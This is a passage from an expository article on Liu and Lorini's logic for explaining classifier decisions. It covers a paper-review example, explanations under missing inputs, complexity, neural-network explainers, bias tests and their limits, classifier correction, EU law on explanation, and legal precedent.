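There are 16 instances and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classifiers. The anonymity rule settles the decision for half the instances. For anonymous papers that are *not* original, the decision can depend only on significance and clarity, and gaining a quality must never turn an acceptance into a rejection. That allows six policies: accept none, accept those that are both significant and clear, accept the significant ones, accept the clear ones, accept those that are either, or accept all. The same six are available for original papers, but because originality must not count against a paper either, the policy for original papers must accept every combination of significance and clarity that the policy for non-original papers accepts.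 For the six original-paper policies, in the order listed, there are 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6 permitted policies for non-original papers, which makes 20 pairs. One pair rejects everything, which breaks the rule about papers with all four qualities, so 19 classifiers remain.

The author's paper is significant, original and anonymous, but not clear. One of the 19 classifiers accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear, so the only AXp under it is or ∧ an. Another accepts anonymous papers that are significant, so the only AXp under it is si ∧ an. These two classifiers share no AXp, so the author has no subjective explanation of an acceptance.

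Now the author learns that the software accepts all original, anonymous papers. The policy for original papers must be "accept all", any of the six policies will do for the rest, and so six classifiers remain. Five of them reject a paper whose only merit is anonymity, which makes or ∧ an an AXp. The sixth accepts every anonymous paper, and its AXp is an alone. Liu and Lorini express what the author now knows as

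[(or ∧ an) → t(1)] □F ⋁_{λ ⊆ or ∧ an} AXp(λ, 1)

The "or" sign ⋁ stands inside □F. The author knows that some part of "original and anonymous", possibly the whole, explains the acceptance, but does not know which part. To find out which, the author need only learn that the software rejects at least one anonymous paper.

One of the example's two slips is that, before the update, the author does not know that the software accepts the paper. Five of the 19 classifiers reject it, including the one that demands all four qualities. (There are five because a classifier that rejects this paper must reject every unclear one, and five of the six policies for clear papers accept something.) With those five, there is no acceptance to explain, so the lack of a subjective explanation is trivial and doesn't depend on minimality. Telling the author the decision repairs the example. The 14 remaining classifiers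 include the two with conflicting AXps, so the conclusion still holds. Bob's case avoids the problem because he knows that the bank refused him.

The other slip is the formula SubAXp(¬an, 0), which should be SubPImp(¬an, 0). Liu and Lorini correctly observe that the author knows that a lack of anonymity is a prime implicant of rejection, but an AXp has to be true of the actual paper, which is anonymous.

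In their short overview, Liu and Lorini pose a computational problem about how much a person must know before a subjective explanation exists. The input is a finite list of known formulas, the set S, and the actual instance, and the task is to determine whether a single term is an AXp under every classifier that fits the list. For Bob, no such term exists until the list includes GBias. But the logic represents only one person's knowledge. A bank choosing what to tell Bob would have to reason about what he already knows, and Liu and Lorini leave a version with several agents to future work.

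### A known rule and an incomplete application

Unlike Bob, an online loan system has the whole rule, but an applicant may leave a box on the form empty. For this case, Liu and Lorini add a set Obs to the classifier model. Obs contains the *visible* features, whose values the system has. The formula Kφ, "the system knows φ", is true if φ is true at every instance that agrees with the actual one on Obs. If Obs is finite, K is therefore the earlier operator [Obs], read as knowledge.

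In their example, a woman who owns a flat in the city centre applies to Alice's bank and forgets to state whether she has a job. She has one, so her instance is {centre, employed, owner}, but the system cannot distinguish it from {centre, owner}. The bank's rule accepts her in one case and refuses her in the other. Hence ¬K t(0) ∧ ¬K t(1) is true, and the system does not know what to decide. It does know what would follow from the missing answer:

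- K(employed → t(1))
- K(employed → AXp(employed ∧ owner, 1))

If she turned out to have no job, ¬employed would explain the refusal. The system can ask for the one fact it needs and has an explanation for either answer. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) addresses the computational side of the same problem by adapting existing algorithms for AXps and CXps to instances with missing values.

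Missing features hinder explanation less than a missing rule does. Whenever the system knows the decision, it also knows an AXp. Liu and Lorini do not state this result, but the proof is short. If K t(c) is true, the visible features alone guarantee c. Removing the superfluous ones from their description, as in the proof of Proposition 6, leaves a prime implicant. This implicant is true of every instance the system cannot rule out, because all of them share the visible features. So if a woman reports that she has a job and owns a flat but leaves out her address, she gets the loan, and the system can explain the decision by employed ∧ owner. Bob had no such explanation, even though he knew the decision and every fact about himself.

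## How far can the framework help to hold automated decisions to account?

Alice could use an AXp, a CXp or the bias test to challenge her refusal if someone can compute them for the bank's actual classifier. How hard that is depends on which of them she needs and on the size of the classifier.

### Checking one classifier or searching through all of them

Four yes/no features give 16 possible instances, so a computer can test any formula about Alice's bank by filling in a table with 16 rows. Thirty features give about a billion rows, which is still feasible, but each additional feature doubles the number of rows.

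The complexity results in the journal article concern a different problem, *satisfiability*, which is to decide whether any classifier model makes a given formula true at some instance. With four features and two decisions, the bank may accept each of the 16 instances, refuse it, or leave it out of S, so there are 3¹⁶ models, about 43 million. A fifth feature raises the number to almost two quadrillion. An auditor rarely has to search through them, because the bank already has a classifier. Satisfiability matters more to somebody drafting rules for lenders, who may want to know whether any classifier could obey all the rules at once.

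Liu and Lorini prove that satisfiability takes polynomial time when the set of features is finite and fixed, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. This result is weaker than it sounds because it treats the number of models as a constant. That number doesn't depend on the formula, but it may be 43 million or far more.

With infinitely many features, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If [∅] is the only modal operator, the problem is NP-complete, like satisfiability in propositional logic. The operator [X] makes the difference because it lets a short formula force a huge model. Let X contain thirty features, and consider

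[∅] ⋀_{p ∈ X} (⟨X \ {p}⟩p ∧ ⟨X \ {p}⟩¬p)

For every instance in S and every feature in X, S also contains an instance with that feature reversed and the rest of X unchanged. S must therefore contain all billion combinations of values for the features in X, although the formula has only sixty short parts. Without [X], a satisfiable formula never needs many more instances than it has modal operators.

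For black boxes with infinitely many features, Lorini gives NEXPTIME as an upper bound on the complexity and leaves the exact complexity open. He suggests looking for easier fragments of the logic, since the definition of a subjective explanation alternates only once between □F and □I.

Liu and Lorini believe their results can be used in practice, but they report no implementation or experiment in their papers. They plan to translate their formulas into S5 and then into propositional logic, where they could use SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment of truth values that satisfies a formula. Geibinger and colleagues built a prototype for their "why this and not that?" explanations. They prove that finding such an explanation in propositional logic is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP.

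### How large a classifier can formal explainers handle?

Other researchers have built programs that compute AXps for neural networks without modal logic. VeriX+, one of the strongest, repeatedly calls a verifier to check whether changing certain pixels of an image could change the network's answer. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by first computing approximate bounds on the network's output, which let it discard many irrelevant pixels at once. It can't discard every pixel that is irrelevant by itself, because several such pixels might change the answer together. In the same way, Carla would still have been refused if she'd had only a job or only a flat, but not if she'd had both.

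Boumazouza and colleagues tested small networks that recognize handwritten digits and road signs. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to compute it:

| network | input values | VeriX+ alone | VeriX+ with FAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 784 | 280 features, 14 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| digits, convolutional | 784 | 160 features, 57 s | 114 features, 34 s |
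| road signs, fully connected | 3,072 | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| road signs, convolutional | 3,072 | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 138 s |

The first network has only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. For a larger image classifier (a ResNet), Boumazouza and colleagues obtained explanations that guarantee the decision but may include unnecessary features.

These guarantees are also narrower than those of Liu and Lorini's AXps. The pixels outside the explanation may change only slightly, by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for road signs, whereas an AXp of Alice's refusal must hold even if she loses her job. The times are therefore little guide to how long it would take to explain the decisions of a loan classifier with yes/no features. The length of the explanations is a separate problem, because few people could use a reason with 224 parts.

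*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead replaces the network with a smaller, approximate one. Any explanation that is sufficient for the small network is sufficient for the original, but it may not be minimal, so the method gradually refines the small network. The paper still calls scalability "a major challenge". Running time depends on the network's depth as well as its input size. In the experiments of *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), the running time of VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, grew moderately as layers were added, and that of the paper's own "Generalize" method grew more steeply.

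Decision trees are easier, since a minimal sufficient reason for a tree's decision takes polynomial time to find, although finding the *smallest* one is NP-hard. Bassan, Huang and Katz (*Unifying Formal Explanations*, 2026) study reasons that, like anchors, only have to preserve the decision with a given probability. Finding a minimal reason of this kind for one person's decision is NP-hard even for a decision tree. Bassan and colleagues can find one in polynomial time for a tree's decisions on average over all inputs if the features are statistically independent. They can do the same for neural networks if a finite data set supplies the probabilities.

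Alice's bank shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that all combinations of features are equally likely. With nothing fixed, the probability of refusal is 5/8. If we fix the fact that Alice has a job, it falls to 1/4, so adding a true fact about her has made the explanation worse. An algorithm that deletes one feature at a time may therefore stop too early. Fixing another feature cannot make the explanation worse on average over all applicants. For example, the probability that two random applicants receive the same decision is about 0.53, and it rises to about 0.81 if they have the same employment status. This average is the easy case, and it helps a regulator who wants to know which features matter to a bank in general. Alice needs an explanation of her own refusal, which is the hard case.

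### What the bias test finds and misses

For a single applicant, the bias test can take much less computation than finding an AXp. It fixes the unprotected features, so with k protected features there are at most 2ᵏ instances to check. If the protected features are gender and address, there are four, however many other features the form includes. A regulator who can submit test applications could check all four without seeing the bank's code. A positive result also supplies evidence that anyone can understand. In Alice's case, the evidence is that the bank would accept an otherwise identical man. She needs no statistics about other customers, and the bank cannot blame some other difference between the two.

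The test detects only direct dependence on a protected feature. Suppose the bank replaces "male" in its rule with an unprotected feature, "works full time". Among its employed applicants without property, 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women work full time. The bank now accepts the men in this group at twice the rate of the women, yet no decision is biased under the definition, because changing only an applicant's gender never changes the outcome. A bank that removes gender from its form therefore always passes, even if another feature stands in for gender. The definition cannot capture the unequal rates because a classifier model contains no probabilities or numbers of applicants.

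Leaving instances out of S can hide even direct dependence on a protected feature. On the medical form, if S contains no pregnant men and only "male" is protected, a pregnant woman has no male counterpart in S. No decision about her can then count as biased under the test, even if the software reads the "male" box and refuses every woman.

The bias test can also be criticised as too strict. Bassan and colleagues report a common complaint that sufficient and contrastive reasons are rigid, because they hold absolutely over a whole domain. The complaint applies to the bias test too, since by Proposition 8 a biased decision is one with a CXp made up of protected features. A classifier with thirty features counts as biased if gender changes the outcome for one pair among its billion instances, even if no such person ever applies. This strictness helps Alice, since she is one of those instances.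 A regulator comparing two banks would also want to know how many people each bank's bias affects.

### Correcting the classifier

Liu and Lorini add an operator for changing a classifier. The formula [c := φ]ψ means that ψ holds after the classifier gives decision c to every instance where φ is true and keeps its other decisions. For example, the following equivalence gives the effect on decision c itself:

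[c := φ]t(c) ↔ (φ ∨ t(c))

Similar equivalences eliminate the operator from any formula, as they do for the operator that updates Φ.

There are two simple ways to remove the gender bias from Alice's bank. The bank could accept everyone who is employed, or it could refuse every employed applicant who owns no property. At Alice's instance, both of these formulas are true:

- [1 := employed]t(1)
- [0 := employed ∧ ¬owner]t(0)

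Neither corrected classifier makes any biased decision, but only the first accepts Alice. The second still refuses her the loan and now also refuses it to men in her position. Each correction changes exactly two of the 16 decisions, so somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than the size of the change.

In *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023) correct a classifier with a set of expert rules. Their method changes a decision only if it conflicts with the rules, and keeps the old decision wherever the rules contradict each other. They prove that for yes/no decisions exactly one method meets their requirements. The method takes linear time for Boolean circuits and polynomial time for decision trees and random forests, if the rules also form a decision tree. By contrast, retraining a classifier on a corrected example does not guarantee that it will classify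 that example correctly.

A classifier can follow the rules and still not be sensible as a whole. In Coste-Marquis and Marquis's example, a loan officer supplies two rules: grant the loan to anyone with a low income and no debts, and refuse anyone who hasn't repaid an earlier loan. The corrected classifier lends to everyone with a low income who has repaid an earlier loan, and to no one else. It refuses people with high incomes who have repaid an earlier loan, because the original classifier refused them and neither rule covers them.

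A ban on bias is harder to use as a rule of this kind. Coste-Marquis and Marquis's rules constrain each instance separately, whereas bias is a relation between instances, and the ban does not determine which of them should change. In his 2022 talk, Lorini sketches a way to express the ban itself. He orders the candidate classifiers in Φ from worse to better, and writes [⪯]φ if φ holds at every classifier at least as good as the current one. An obligation is then

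Oblig φ = ◇F[⪯]φ

so φ is obligatory if it holds from some classifier upwards, and Oblig ¬GBias expresses a ban on bias. Lorini's ordering may leave some classifiers unranked against each other. If it ranks both corrections above the bank's present rule but not against each other, Oblig ¬GBias is true, but so are Oblig t(1) and Oblig t(0) for Alice. The bank would have a duty to accept her and a duty to refuse her.

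### What the law requires

In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) suggest that logical methods can help to make automated decisions explainable and controllable. They cite Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and protects the right to contest them. For judicial decisions, they cite Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR imposes a more specific duty to explain, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

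The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. A customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria and so could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles behind the result, but does not have to disclose the algorithm. If it invokes trade secrets, an authority or court can examine the material in private. One possible form of explanation mentioned in the judgment is telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

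A CXp does almost exactly that. An AXp helps with another of the customer's concerns, which is whether the data were accurate. If both entries in Alice's AXp are correct, the bank would have refused her even if it had made mistakes elsewhere on her form, so she needs to check only those two. Neither kind of explanation covers the rest of the procedure, such as where the company got its data or how it turned them into yes/no features.

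Explanations can also reveal a secret decision rule. Suppose Alice's bank sends four letters, each giving one of the AXps ¬employed, ¬male ∧ ¬owner, employed ∧ male, and employed ∧ owner. Together these cover every possible applicant, so customers who compared the letters would know the whole rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make certain decisions about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. An AXp could supply some of those elements. It cannot describe the system's role, because a classifier model has a single function f and doesn't represent, for example, a loan officer who may follow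 or overrule the software.

It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable. The general date of application is still 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, will not apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rule that classifies such systems as high-risk, so a bank might argue that Article 86 does not apply to it before that date.

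### Past cases as a classifier

Courts must also keep their decisions consistent with earlier ones. Liu and colleagues apply the logic to the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent, in which a case consists of *factors*, legally relevant facts that each favour one side. The factors become the classifier's features, and its possible decisions are 1 (the plaintiff wins), 0 (the defendant wins) and ? (earlier cases leave the judge free to decide either way).

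Their example concerns the misuse of trade secrets. Three factors favour the plaintiff: the defendant obtained the secret by deception, the defendant bribed an employee, or the plaintiff took security measures. Three others favour the defendant: the information could be obtained elsewhere, the product could be reverse-engineered, or the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. In case c₁ there was deception and the plaintiff had taken security measures, but the information could be obtained elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. The judge decided for the plaintiff because of the deception.

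Deception therefore outweighs those two opposing factors together. A court that later faces the same facts without the disclosure must also decide for the plaintiff. If the only factors are bribery and reverse-engineerability, c₁ doesn't determine the decision.

To translate c₁ into the logic, Liu and colleagues keep the judge's reason and all the opposing factors, and drop the security measures, which the judge did not rely on. The translation has the form ⟨∅⟩(… ∧ t(1)), which requires the classifier to give 1 to that combination. They also impose two conditions on the model. S must be a complete domain, and a decision for one side must still hold when factors for that side are added or factors against it are removed.

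Liu and colleagues then prove that a collection of cases is consistent exactly when some classifier model satisfies these conditions and the translations of all the cases. If the cases are consistent, one can build the classifier by giving each combination of factors the decision that a precedent forces, or ? if none does. If they are inconsistent, two precedents force opposite decisions on the same combination. Six factors and three possible decisions allow 3⁶⁴ classifiers on a complete domain, but one can check consistency without searching through them. It is enough to compare the cases in pairs, because Horty's definitions imply that two cases with opposite outcomes conflict exactly when each judge's reason was also present in the other case.

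For example, suppose a judge decides for the defendant, despite deception and bribery, because the information was obtainable elsewhere. This conflicts with c₁, where the information was also obtainable elsewhere and the deception prevailed. (Liu and colleagues print this example with reverse-engineerability as the judge's reason, which would cause no conflict, because that factor is absent from c₁.)

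The translation also yields "deception, and not reverse-engineerable" as an explanation of c₁. Any case that fits this description must go to the plaintiff, because c₁ establishes that deception outweighs the other two factors for the defendant. c₁ doesn't establish how deception compares with reverse-engineerability, so the explanation has to require that factor to be absent. Liu and colleagues call this a *weak* AXp, since it guarantees the outcome but may not be minimal. If a later court held that deception outweighs all three opposing factors, "deception" alone would guarantee the outcome.

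A lawyer is in much the same position as Bob here. The precedents are compatible with many classifiers. The weak AXp is sufficient under all of them, but whether it is minimal depends on decisions that no court has yet made.

Liu and colleagues suggest that their model could help analyse opaque software that predicts the outcome of cases. People would first have to identify the factors and decide which side each one favours. The model also covers only new cases that are at least as strong as a precedent. Liu and colleagues leave for future work looser analogies between cases and methods for learning from past decisions which side a factor favours.
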